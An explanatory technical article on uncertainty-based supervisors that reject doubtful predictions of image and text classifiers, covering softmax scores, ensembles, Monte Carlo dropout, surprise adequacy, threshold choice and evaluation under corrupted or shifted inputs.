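# Testing uncertainty-based supervisors of image and text classifiers with corrupted and shifted inputs

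## What is an uncertainty-based supervisor, and why test it on changed inputs?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a film review, one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, and even good ones make mistakes. An uncertainty-based supervisor is a second component that checks each of the classifier's predictions while the system is running. Each prediction comes with an uncertainty score, a number that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be wrong. If the score is below a threshold, the rest of the system uses the prediction. Otherwise the supervisor rejects it and triggers a fallback, such as asking a human to look at the input.

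Suppose a car's classifier reads traffic signs from a camera, and mud splashes onto the lens. *Filtering-out poor-quality images for data preparation* (2026) counts lens dirt and lens blur among the most prominent camera problems in traffic-sign images. In *CURE-TSR*, a collection of more than two million sign images, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) laid dirt patterns over street scenes at five levels of severity. Accuracy did not always fall as the severity rose, because the added dirt does not necessarily cover the sign. The car needs a supervisor that rejects the pictures the classifier gets wrong. A supervisor that rejected every picture taken through a dirty lens would also throw away many correct readings.

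### The supervisor and its fallback

Supervisors usually compute the score from the classifier's softmax output. The network's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits z into values p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k). These values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. If the logits for "stop", "yield" and "no entry" are 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the classifier predicts "stop". If the first logit is 6 instead, the top value is 0.98. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute many overconfident predictions to the exponential function's rapid growth. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top softmax value averaged 91%.

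A network of this kind returns a label for any input, even noise. Weiss and Tonella (2021), in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, contrast this with a person, who can say "I do not know". Their supervisor adds that option by accepting an input x if its uncertainty score u(x) is below the threshold t and rejecting it otherwise.

What happens after a rejection depends on the application. Weiss and Tonella (2022) suggest in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, the longer journal version of their study, that a self-driving car could switch on its warning lights and come slowly to a stop. A diagnostic system could pass the scan to a doctor, and a customer-facing service could ask the user for more information and try again. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*,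 want the fallback in a car to be a "safe-track" that contains no machine learning, so that engineers can certify it by conventional methods. All of these fallbacks have drawbacks. A car that stops whenever an image is smudged is of little use, so the number of rejected predictions matters as well as the number of errors caught.

Machine-learning researchers study nearly the same arrangement under the name "selective classification", in which a classifier can abstain. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace it to a 1957 paper by C.-K. Chow on character recognition. The pattern has since appeared in robotics. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a monitor that runs beside a robot's control network and sends its score to a separate supervisor, which might request help or hand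 over to a tested stopping routine. The paper's experiments evaluate only the score, not the supervisor or the fallback.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Weiss and Tonella distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from suboptimal training or configuration of the model, such as training data that omit some of the inputs the system will encounter. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in what is being predicted, so even a perfect model would face it. In their handwritten digit examples, a stroke that could be a 1 or a 4 causes aleatoric uncertainty because nobody can tell which the writer meant. A 4 written as the Roman numeral IV causes epistemic uncertainty in a classifier trained only on Arabic numerals, because the right answer is clear and the classifier could learn it from more training data.

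The muddy lens can produce either kind. A person can easily read a sign through a thin film of dirt, but a classifier trained only on clean pictures may fail to, and more training would help. If a clot of mud covers the first digit of a speed limit, the picture no longer contains the information that distinguishes 30 from 80, so only a better picture would help.

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), which also deals with traffic signs, divides the sources of uncertainty in a more practical way. It distinguishes limits of the model, poor input quality (rain, a steamed-up lens, dirt on the sensor) and use outside the intended scope, such as driving a car built for German roads in another country. A GPS reading can reveal that the car is in another country without using the softmax output.

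Testers also need to know what kind of input they are feeding in. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, give definitions that keep the cases apart:

- A corrupted input is an ordinary input after a realistic change that leaves its correct label alone, such as a stop sign behind a film of dirt.
- An ambiguous input has more than one label with a probability above zero, such as the speed limit with the hidden digit.
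- An invalid input has no correct label on the list. A shop sign that the camera has cropped by mistake would be one.

They treat adversarial inputs as separate from all of these, because an attacker makes them with small changes meant to fool one particular model. Corruption and ambiguity are harder to separate in practice than in theory, as the mud example shows, because a severe enough corruption destroys the evidence for the label it is supposed to preserve.

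The right response differs from case to case. Weiss and colleagues illustrate this with a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If a patient has a type of implant that is rare in the training data, a human expert can label the image, and the developers can add it to the next round of training. If the image does not contain enough information, the system should output a probability, which the patient can use to decide about further tests. If someone uploads something other than an ultrasound image, the system should reject it and raise an alert.

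A single uncertainty score does not distinguish these cases. Weiss and colleagues searched for ambiguous images among the 300 with the most uncertain softmax output in a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits. They picked out 18 candidates but judged only a few clearly ambiguous. Some of the rest were invalid, and others were ordinary digits for which the model's output was uncertain. In their tests of 16 supervisors, those that were best at detecting ambiguous inputs did worse on corrupted and invalid ones, and vice versa.

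Natural shifts are changes that nobody applied on purpose. For example, a car crosses a border and meets stop signs in another typeface, or a hospital buys a classifier trained on another hospital's scans. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) sort shifts by whether the input still belongs to one of the classifier's classes. They imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. It can still correctly label a blurred ape, or an ape of a breed absent from the training data. A meerkat or a house number belongs to neither class, so any prediction is wrong. They object that research on detecting unfamiliar inputs has tested almost exclusively with new classes like the meerkat, although failures on blurred or unusual apes are just as much a part of real use.

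### Ranking and calibration

A softmax value of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance that the prediction is correct if the classifier is calibrated. Calibration means that among all predictions with confidence t, a share t is correct. Formally, Pr(Y = ŷ(X) | s(X) = t) = t for every t, where ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true one and s the confidence. Ranking is a separate property, which requires only that wrong predictions have higher uncertainty scores than correct ones.

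A supervisor with a movable threshold depends on how well the confidence scores rank right predictions above wrong ones. Suppose a classifier makes five predictions, three right with confidences of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and two wrong with 0.95 and 0.94. It is poorly calibrated, since its average confidence is about 97% and only 60% of its answers are right, but a threshold at 0.96 separates the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly. Now suppose another classifier is right 80% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) similarly proves that, in two-class prediction, a perfectly calibrated predictor can be useless for classification, while an uncalibrated one whose outputs all sit just above or just below 0.5 can classify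 without error.

If f is a strictly increasing function, then u(x) < t exactly when f(u(x)) < f(t), so a supervisor that uses f(u) with the threshold f(t) accepts the same inputs as one that uses u with the threshold t. Weiss and Tonella rely on this when they define an uncertainty score by its order alone. For the same reason, recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot improve a supervisor.

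Temperature scaling, the most common fix for overconfidence, is a partial exception. It divides all logits by one constant T before the softmax, which keeps the order of classes within an input but can change the order of inputs. For example, in a problem with ten classes, input A might have one class a single logit below the top class and the rest too far below to matter, while input B has all nine other classes 3.5 logits below the top. At T = 1 the top softmax values are 0.73 for A and 0.79 for B. At T = 2 they are about 0.62 and 0.39, so B is now the more uncertain input. In practice the gain is small. Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, made calibration much better but hardly changed how well the classifier selected which predictions to withhold. Averaging five separately trained networks did change this, because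 it reorders the inputs.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had already shown that confidence scores can be poorly calibrated and still rank predictions usefully. Their 2017 conference paper proposed the top softmax value as a baseline that more complex scores should beat. They measured ranking with the AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one; 0.5 is chance. On handwritten digits, the wrong predictions had an average confidence of 86%, yet the AUROC was 0.97. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 66% and 0.87, and on film reviews 74% and 0.82. All of these test inputs came from the same source as the training data.

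Calibration still matters when a system uses the uncertainty score itself, for example to weigh the chance of an error against its consequences. Groß and colleagues define uncertainty as the probability that a sign is misread, so they have to check the stated probabilities.

### From a baseline to structured tests

By 2019 researchers had proposed many supervisors but had no common way to compare them. Henriksson and colleagues wrote that each had been tested in its own scenario with its own measure, so nobody could tell which worked best, or whether any worked at all. Their framework compares supervisors using the same data, the same measures and the same model under supervision. It pairs four familiar datasets with outliers to make six test cases: handwritten digits against letters from other alphabets, small photographs against photographs from another collection, a simulated sunny motorway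 against fog and against city streets, and real daytime driving against night and against rain.

Four plots show each supervisor's behaviour. Two show how well it separates outliers from familiar inputs at different thresholds, one shows the distribution of scores in each group, and the last shows the classifier's error rate as the supervisor accepts fewer inputs. Seven numbers summarize the plots. Five measure how well the supervisor separates the two groups, including the AUROC and the share of outliers missed when the supervisor rejects 95% of familiar inputs. The other two, called "coverage breakpoints", are the share of inputs the supervisor can accept while the classifier keeps its original accuracy and the share it can accept without accepting any outliers.

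Their first example shows why AUROC alone is not enough to judge a supervisor. A softmax supervisor on a photograph classifier with 91.9% accuracy reached a seemingly good AUROC of 0.857, but it could accept only about 23% of the inputs if accuracy on the mixed data was to return to its original level. Some of the predictions with the highest confidence were wrong, so even the strictest threshold would not have removed every error.

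A limitation of the framework is that it counts every outlier as an error. This is fair for a Greek letter given to a digit classifier, but less so for a picture taken in fog, which a classifier may well get right. In their 2021 study, Weiss and Tonella instead measured how many inputs the supervisor accepts and how accurate the classifier is on them. They tested several kinds of score on four image tasks, including traffic signs, with both unaltered and corrupted pictures.

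### A threshold from familiar data

The tests include corrupted pictures because of how developers must choose the threshold. For an ordinary detector, they would collect examples of both groups and find the threshold that best balances misses against false alarms. Weiss and Tonella explain that this fails for a supervisor because the failures that matter at runtime are unknown in advance, and the few that developers do know of may not resemble the rest. Developers instead choose a tolerable false alarm rate, say 1% of correct predictions, and use the threshold that produces it on unaltered validation data. The car's supervisor therefore uses a threshold set on clean pictures, even though it is needed most when the lens is dirty.

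Two things can go wrong at that point. The uncertainty scores of wrong predictions can fall below the threshold, in which case a different threshold would help if we knew where to set it. Or wrong predictions can stop generally scoring higher than correct ones, and then no threshold helps. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems* (2025), a study of systems that recognise human activities from sensor data, illustrates the first problem. One of its scores worked poorly on activities and datasets absent from training, where uncertainty tended to fall, and the study describes choosing another threshold without insight from the test data as challenging.

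Rabanser and Papernot found evidence of the second when they corrupted small photographs. As the corruption grew more severe, the classifier's choice of what to withhold moved further from the ideal. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) studies networks that label every pixel of an image. Under strong noise and blur, a measure of overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.764 to 0.186, while the AUROC of the uncertainty score fell only from 0.765 to 0.655. Even so, withholding the uncertain pixels helped little, because most of the remaining ones were wrong too. The paper suggests switching strategy when the AUROC drops, but measuring the AUROC requires correct labels for some of the new data, which a car on a muddy road would not have.

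Weiss and Tonella conclude in the journal version of their paper, "Use a supervisor, as it is always effective." Effective here means that accuracy on accepted inputs was at least as high as accuracy without a supervisor, which is a low bar. On handwritten digits, with the simplest softmax score and a threshold set for 1% false alarms, the supervisor accepted 98% of unaltered images, and the classifier was right on 97% of those. The supervisor accepted 82% of corrupted images, and the classifier was right on 85% of those, compared with 76% of all corrupted images. But with the same threshold, the share of errors among accepted predictions rose from about 3% on unaltered images to 15% on corrupted ones.

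Testers use three kinds of test set to find out how a supervisor handles changed inputs. A nominal test set contains unaltered inputs from the same source as the training data, such as images from a day's driving with a clean camera lens. A partly corrupted test set mixes such inputs with corrupted ones, as when the lens gets dirty during the drive. In a fully corrupted test set, every input is corrupted.

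## How is uncertainty turned into a score?

A supervisor compares one number per input with its threshold. Summarizing the softmax output requires the least computation, because the classifier already produces that output. Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and Flipout networks instead produce several outputs for the same input, so the score can also reflect how much they differ. Surprise adequacy and autoencoders measure how far an input lies from the training data, without using softmax values.

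### Scores from a single prediction

Suppose the traffic-sign classifier outputs 0.6 for "stop", 0.3 for "yield" and 0.1 for "no entry". Four formulas for summarizing such an output, with values p_1 to p_C for C classes, are in common use:

- The maximum softmax probability is max p_c, here 0.6.
- The gap between the top two classes is here 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. A small gap suggests that a slight change to the picture could change the predicted label.
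- The softmax entropy is −Σ p_c ln p_c, here 0.898 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln C, when all classes are equal.
- DeepGini is 1 − Σ p_c², here 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54.

The maximum and the gap are confidence scores, so a supervisor subtracts them from 1 to get uncertainty scores of 0.4 and 0.7.

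Feng, Wan and colleagues introduced the DeepGini score for software testing in *DeepGini* (2019). They wanted to find the test inputs that a classifier probably gets wrong, so that people could label those first. The score is the chance that two labels drawn at random according to the softmax output differ. Feng and colleagues consider entropy almost equivalent but prefer their formula because it needs no logarithms and can be explained without information theory. They also prove that DeepGini has a single maximum, where all classes are equally probable. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) point out that one minus the maximum softmax probability has the same property. The gap between the two highest probabilities lacks this property when there are more than two classes, because it is zero both for (0.5, 0.5, 0) and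 for three equal values.

With three classes the formulas can disagree about which input is more uncertain. Here are four outputs, with all scores written so that higher means more uncertain:

| Softmax output | 1 − maximum | 1 − gap | Entropy | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.898 | 0.540 |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.950 | 0.560 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
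| (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.819 | 0.465 |

The outputs rank in a different order in each column. The third output is the most uncertain by the maximum and the gap, because its top two classes are equally likely. It is the least uncertain by entropy, because the third class has zero probability.

With two classes, these differences disappear. Let p be the larger of the two softmax values, which lies between 0.5 and 1. One minus the maximum is 1 − p, one minus the gap is 2(1 − p), DeepGini is 2p(1 − p), and entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). For p = 0.7 the scores are 0.3, 0.6, 0.42 and 0.61, and for p = 0.9 they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.18 and 0.33. Because all four fall as p rises, they rank any set of inputs in the same order, and supervisors with matching thresholds accept the same inputs.

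This equivalence appears in Weiss and Tonella's results for a classifier that labelled film reviews positive or negative. They sorted the reviews by each score and measured how early the misclassified ones appeared, on a scale where random order gives about 50%. All four scores reached 73.52% on unaltered reviews and 68.93% after the researchers added corrupted ones.

With two classes, the maximum, the gap, DeepGini and entropy all rank inputs in the same order of uncertainty, but their correlations with correctness can differ. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *UncertaintyZoo*, a toolkit with 29 scores for language models, tested a model that detects vulnerabilities in program code. The maximum and the gap both had correlations of size 0.106 with correctness, while DeepGini had 0.118 and entropy 0.127. These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight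 line. With two classes, the gap is a straight-line function of the maximum, so its correlation is the same size, but DeepGini and entropy are curved functions of the maximum, so theirs can differ.

### Several predictions for one input

The scores above all depend on a single network's output. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, use a sketch of a two-class problem to explain why this can mislead. The network has fitted a curve through training examples that cover a narrow range, and the curve keeps rising outside that range. Far from the examples, the curve is so high that the softmax function turns it into a probability of about 1. But many other curves also fit the examples, and they spread apart outside the range, so taking all of them into account gives a less confident answer.

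A Bayesian neural network represents uncertainty by giving each weight (a number learned in training) a probability distribution instead of a single value. By Bayes' rule, the distribution after training is p(θ|D) = p(D|θ)p(θ)/p(D), where θ stands for the weights and D for the training data. Computing p(D) requires integrating over every possible setting of the weights, which is infeasible for networks of practical size. Monte Carlo dropout and Flipout therefore approximate p(θ|D). Deep ensembles started as a non-Bayesian alternative, but researchers have since given them Bayesian interpretations.

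**Monte Carlo dropout** applies dropout, a common training technique, when the network makes predictions. During training, a dropout layer sets randomly chosen neurons to zero, which helps prevent the network from fitting its training examples too closely. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on and run the same picture through the network T times. Each pass drops different neurons and so gives a somewhat different softmax output, and the prediction is the average of the T outputs. Gal and Ghahramani show mathematically that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a model called a deep Gaussian process.

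Monte Carlo dropout works with any network that already has dropout layers, without retraining, but each prediction takes T passes. Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run at the same time, so a prediction takes no longer than a single pass. But Weiss and Tonella point out in their journal paper that a device with limited resources may not be able to do this. They ranked a test set of handwritten digits in about 1 second with any of the four softmax formulas and in 221 seconds with Monte Carlo dropout at 200 passes.

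**A deep ensemble** consists of several complete networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train M networks of the same design, with M = 5 as the default. Each network starts from different random weights and is trained on the data in a different order. At runtime every network classifies the picture, and the ensemble averages their softmax outputs. Older ensembles often give each network a different random sample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made results worse, and they note that such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. An ensemble needs no special layers, but it takes M times as much computation for training and prediction, and M times as much storage, as a single network.

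**A Flipout network** learns a mean and a spread for each weight. Every pass uses weights W = W̄ + ΔW, where W̄ contains the means and ΔW contains random deviations. Networks process pictures in batches, and drawing a separate ΔW for each picture would take too much computation and memory. But if the whole batch shares one draw, the same deviations affect every picture, so averaging over the batch does not remove the noise, and training is slower.

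*Flipout* (Wen, Vicol and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem by flipping signs. It draws one set of weight deviations, ΔW, per batch and, for each picture, two random lists of +1s and −1s, one for the rows of the weight matrix and one for its columns. Each deviation is multiplied by the signs for its row and column. A weight with a shared deviation of 0.2 is therefore 0.2 above its mean for some pictures and 0.2 below it for others. The deviations are independent and symmetric around zero, so flipping their signs leaves their distribution unchanged. A pass needs two matrix multiplications per layer instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation. To get an uncertainty score, the supervisor runs the same picture through the network repeatedly, as with dropout.

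Flipout networks can also be hard to train. Weiss and Tonella replaced the main layers of their classifiers with Flipout layers and removed the dropout layers. On traffic signs, training sometimes failed to produce a usable model, so they ran it several times and reported one successful run. In further experiments, accuracy often stayed flat for a long time before rising, and in some runs it had not begun to rise after 200 passes through the training data.

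The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) compares the resources such methods need with those a single network needs. The table gives its figures, where M is the number of ensemble members and S is the number of passes. The Flipout row uses the survey's entry for the broader family of networks that learn a distribution over weights.

| Method | Training | Prediction | Requirements |
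|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1× | 1× | none |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1× | S× | dropout layers |
| Deep ensemble | M× | M× | storage for M networks |
| Flipout network | 2× | S× | special layers, twice as many parameters |

### From several predictions to one number

The supervisor still has to reduce these outputs to a single score. Write p_m for the softmax output of member or pass m, and p̄ for the average over all M of them. Weiss and Tonella use four scores:

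- Mean softmax is the highest value in p̄. It is a confidence score, so the supervisor subtracts it from 1.
- The variation ratio is the share of members whose top class differs from the class that the ensemble chooses.
- Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average, H(p̄).
- Mutual information is H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m), the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the members.

An example with two classes shows how these scores differ. Suppose three members output (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.1). Their average is (0.667, 0.333), with an entropy of 0.64 nats. The members' entropies are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.33, which average 0.38, so the mutual information is about 0.25. If all three members instead output (0.667, 0.333), the average and its entropy stay the same, but each member's entropy is also 0.64, so the mutual information is 0. Mean softmax is 0.667 in both cases, and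 the variation ratio is one third in the first case and 0 in the second.

The usual interpretation is that mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy of the members measures aleatoric uncertainty. In the first case, the members have learned different things from the same training data, and more data might resolve their disagreement. In the second, they are all equally uncertain about the picture. A supervisor that uses mutual information would accept the second prediction at any threshold above 0, even though that prediction has a one in three chance of being wrong if the softmax values are calibrated. Mutual information is therefore better suited to choosing which new examples to label for training than to catching every kind of error.

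Gillis and Trappenberg call dividing uncertainty into two kinds a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model. They also report a criticism of mutual information: it can stay low when each member spreads its probability across the classes, even if the members' outputs clearly differ. For example, three members might output (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). Each gives a different class the highest probability, so the variation ratio is two thirds, whichever class the ensemble predicts. But the mutual information is 0.07, well below its value in the two-class example, where two of the three members agreed.

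The variation ratio limits which false alarm rates a developer can choose. With M members it can only be 0, 1/M, 2/M and so on, up to (M − 1)/M, so an ensemble of five has at most five different scores. Suppose such an ensemble classifies 1,000 validation pictures correctly. All five members choose the same class on 900 of them, one member differs on 70, and two or more differ on 30. A threshold between 0 and 0.2 rejects 10% of these correct predictions, and one between 0.2 and 0.4 rejects 3%, so no threshold gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

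Errors on which all the members agree are a more serious problem because they have a score of 0, the same as the 900 unanimous correct predictions. The supervisor can reject them only by rejecting everything. Using 50 members shrinks the steps to 0.02 and makes unanimous errors rarer if the added members sometimes choose another class, but it takes ten times as much computation. The other three scores vary continuously even with few members.

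### Scores that do not use the softmax output

Studies of supervisors often compare uncertainty scores with other kinds of scores, such as surprise adequacy. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduced it as a way to choose test inputs. Surprise adequacy measures how much the network's activation trace for an input differs from its traces for the training data. An activation trace is the list of values that chosen neurons, usually those of one late layer, take when the network processes an input. Developers record the traces of all training inputs in advance. For classifiers, each of the three main variants can compare the new trace with the training traces of the class that the network predicted.

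The likelihood-based variant estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new one. It places a small bell curve on every training trace, averages the curves' heights at the new trace to get a density f, and returns −log f. A new trace in a sparse region has a low density and so a high surprise.

The distance-based variant divides the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the predicted class by the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of any other class. If the first distance is 2 and the second is 4, the surprise is 0.5. If the first rises to 6 and the second stays at 4, the surprise is 1.5. The same deviation therefore gives a higher surprise where two classes lie close together.

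Both variants compare each new input with many stored traces. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) needed a faster method for networks that label every pixel of a road scene. In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, a study with the carmaker Hyundai, they summarize the training traces by their mean μ and covariance matrix S, which records how much the neurons' values vary and how they vary together. The surprise of a trace a is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, √((a − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − μ)), which measures distance relative to the usual variation. For example, if two neurons vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 5, a deviation of 5 in the first neuron alone gives a distance of 5, while the same deviation in the second alone gives a distance of 1. Once the developers have computed μ and S, the time per prediction no longer depends on the size of the training set.

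In Weiss and Tonella's timings on handwritten digits, the softmax formulas took about 1 second, the Mahalanobis variant 60 seconds, the likelihood-based variant 152 and the distance-based variant 1,060. They calculate that the distance-based variant could need more than 98 gigabytes of memory if it processed the digits in eight parallel threads with 32 images each. The likelihood-based variant can also crash because of rounding errors. Their software prevents most of these crashes and returns a surprise of 0 in the rare cases that remain. That default is reasonable for sorting test inputs, but a supervisor using it could accept a prediction because the calculation failed.

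An autoencoder is a separate network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Developers train it on the classifier's training inputs, so it should reconstruct similar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The score is the reconstruction error, for example the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels. An autoencoder trained only on pictures of clean traffic signs might reconstruct a muddy sign without the mud, which would give a large error.

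Weiss and colleagues compared 16 supervisors and included autoencoders as examples that do not use the predicted probabilities. An autoencoder is a second network that has to be trained and run. Its reconstruction error also does not depend on the classifier, so the score for the muddy sign is the same whether the classifier reads the sign correctly or not.

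## How is the threshold set, and how is a supervisor graded?

A supervisor's behavior depends on both its score and its threshold. Testers can grade it at the chosen threshold or over all possible thresholds, and the two grades can conflict.

### A threshold from false alarms alone

Weiss and Tonella set the threshold from an allowed false alarm rate ε on unaltered validation data, and their experiments use rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. If the classifier labels 5,000 validation images correctly and ε is 1%, the threshold is the 50th highest uncertainty score among those images.

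This method does not use the wrong predictions in the validation set because, as noted above, they may not resemble the errors that occur in use. The same applies to the extra errors developers could easily produce by blurring a few images. As a result, the method gives no guarantee about how many errors the supervisor will catch, and its guarantee about false alarms covers only conditions like those in the validation set.

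The rule comes from earlier work on self-driving cars by Stocco and colleagues (2019), *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. They trained autoencoders on images from normal driving and fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors on normal images. They set the threshold at the error value with a share ε of the area under the curve above it. In their worked example, the curve has shape 15 and rate 392, which gives an average error of 0.038 and a threshold of about 0.065 for ε = 1%. A fitted curve allows values of ε as small as 1 in 10,000, for which simple counting would need a very large validation set, but the threshold then depends on how well the curve fits the largest errors.

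Counting is imprecise when the validation set is small. With 1,000 correct predictions, the ten highest scores determine the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, and the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%. Rabanser and Papernot therefore advise using a large held-out set and conservative statistical bounds.

Some developers care less about false alarms than about errors among the predictions the system uses. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) set thresholds to limit those errors on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The method tries a fixed list of thresholds on labelled calibration images, counts the errors among the accepted images at each one, and computes an upper bound on the true error rate. It keeps the threshold that accepts the most images while the bound stays below a target. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 5%, softmax entropy accepted 84.8%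 of the test images, and 2.05% of those were misclassified.

Such a bound needs a lot of data. Gogulapati's bound has to hold for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size at once. By its formula, the bound drops below 5% only if the threshold accepts at least 171 calibration images, even when none of them are errors. With 250 calibration images, no threshold could meet the target for a score based on distance from the predicted class. The guarantee also assumes that later images come from the same source as the calibration images, so it would not cover images taken through a dirty lens.

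### Tuning on examples of the expected threat

The alternative is to tune the threshold using examples of the inputs that the supervisor should catch. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) used two tools that check whether an image is a valid input. One applies the false alarm rule. The other, DAIV, also needs a set of anomalous images and picks the threshold that best separates them from the ordinary ones. For handwritten digits, the anomalous images were pictures of clothing. Clothing looks nothing like a digit, so a threshold that separates the two may be of little use for smudged digits. But if the anomalies resemble ordinary inputs too closely, the tool raises many false alarms.

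Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, measured how much such examples help. They combined three image datasets, two network designs and four scores into 24 supervisors and exposed each to nine threats: three sets of images from new classes, three corruptions (brightness, pixelization and blur) and three adversarial attacks. For each threat they tuned the threshold on four different sets:

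- nominal images only
- nominal images and examples of that threat
- nominal images and examples of the eight other threats
- nominal images and examples of all nine threats

They then tested every threshold on fresh nominal images mixed with fresh examples of the threat. The supervisor was supposed to reject wrong predictions, whether or not the image was unusual.

Dang and colleagues first chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected predictions that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong predictions that the supervisor rejects). In 116 of 864 runs, this produced a supervisor that rejected every test image, because the tuning sets had unequal numbers of correct and wrong predictions. If 80% of the predictions in a set are wrong, rejecting everything gives a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.89. To try to fix this,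 they either repeated examples from the smaller group until the groups were of similar size or replaced F1 with the g-mean. The g-mean is the square root of the product of recall and the share of correct predictions that the supervisor accepts, so it is 0 for a supervisor that rejects everything.

Examples of the actual threat helped most, and examples of other threats were a poor substitute. The researchers compared tuning on nominal images alone with tuning on nominal images plus other threats, using the better method for each (the g-mean for the first, and F1 with repeated examples for the second). Nominal images alone gave better results by g-mean and equally good ones by F1. Once the eight other threats were in the tuning set, adding the actual threat made no significant difference, because its examples were only a small part of the set.

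To explain this, the researchers looked closely at one case in which the results varied a great deal. A Mahalanobis score supervised a CIFAR-10 classifier during an adversarial attack. The AUROC was 0.848 in every row of this table, since it does not depend on the threshold:

| Tuning set | Errors caught (g-mean) | False alarm rate (g-mean) | Errors caught (F1) | False alarm rate (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
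| Nominal only | 91% | 32% | 97% | 45% |
| Nominal and this attack | 88% | 29% | 91% | 32% |
| Nominal and other threats | 61% | 16% | 94% | 35% |

With the other threats in the set, the scores of both correct and wrong predictions spread widely. The g-mean then peaked at a threshold so high that the supervisor missed 39% of the errors.

For threats that nobody has foreseen, these results support Weiss and Tonella's choice of nominal data, but they give less support to the false alarm rule itself. Many studies set the threshold so that the supervisor accepts 95% of correct predictions, allowing 5% false alarms. Even on nominal images alone, this gave significantly lower F1 and g-mean than picking the threshold by g-mean. The g-mean threshold takes account of the errors in the nominal set, and in the tests it caught more errors but raised more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends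 on the consequences of a rejection. Few drivers would accept a car that hesitates at a third of the signs it reads correctly. The statistical tests compare ranks over 216 cases, so they show which method did better more consistently but not by how much. Only three of the nine threats were corruptions.

Weiss and Tonella (2023), in *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks*, suggest letting operators change the threshold after release, for instance when the inputs change. An operator would notice a sudden rise in rejections but, without correct labels, could not tell whether the extra rejected predictions were wrong or correct.

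### Grading at one threshold

Recall and the false alarm rate describe the supervisor separately from the classifier. Weiss and Tonella wanted to grade the two together, because the system never uses a rejected prediction and its accuracy on those inputs does not matter. They combine two quantities:

- Supervised accuracy A is the classifier's accuracy on accepted inputs only.
- The acceptance rate Δ is the share of all inputs that the supervisor accepts.

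A supervisor can raise accuracy (A) at the expense of the acceptance rate (Δ) by rejecting all but the easiest inputs, or do the reverse by accepting everything. The S₁-score therefore combines the two as their harmonic mean, 2AΔ / (A + Δ). The more general S_β = (1 + β²)AΔ / (β²A + Δ) gives more weight to acceptance when β is above 1 and more to accuracy when β is below 1.

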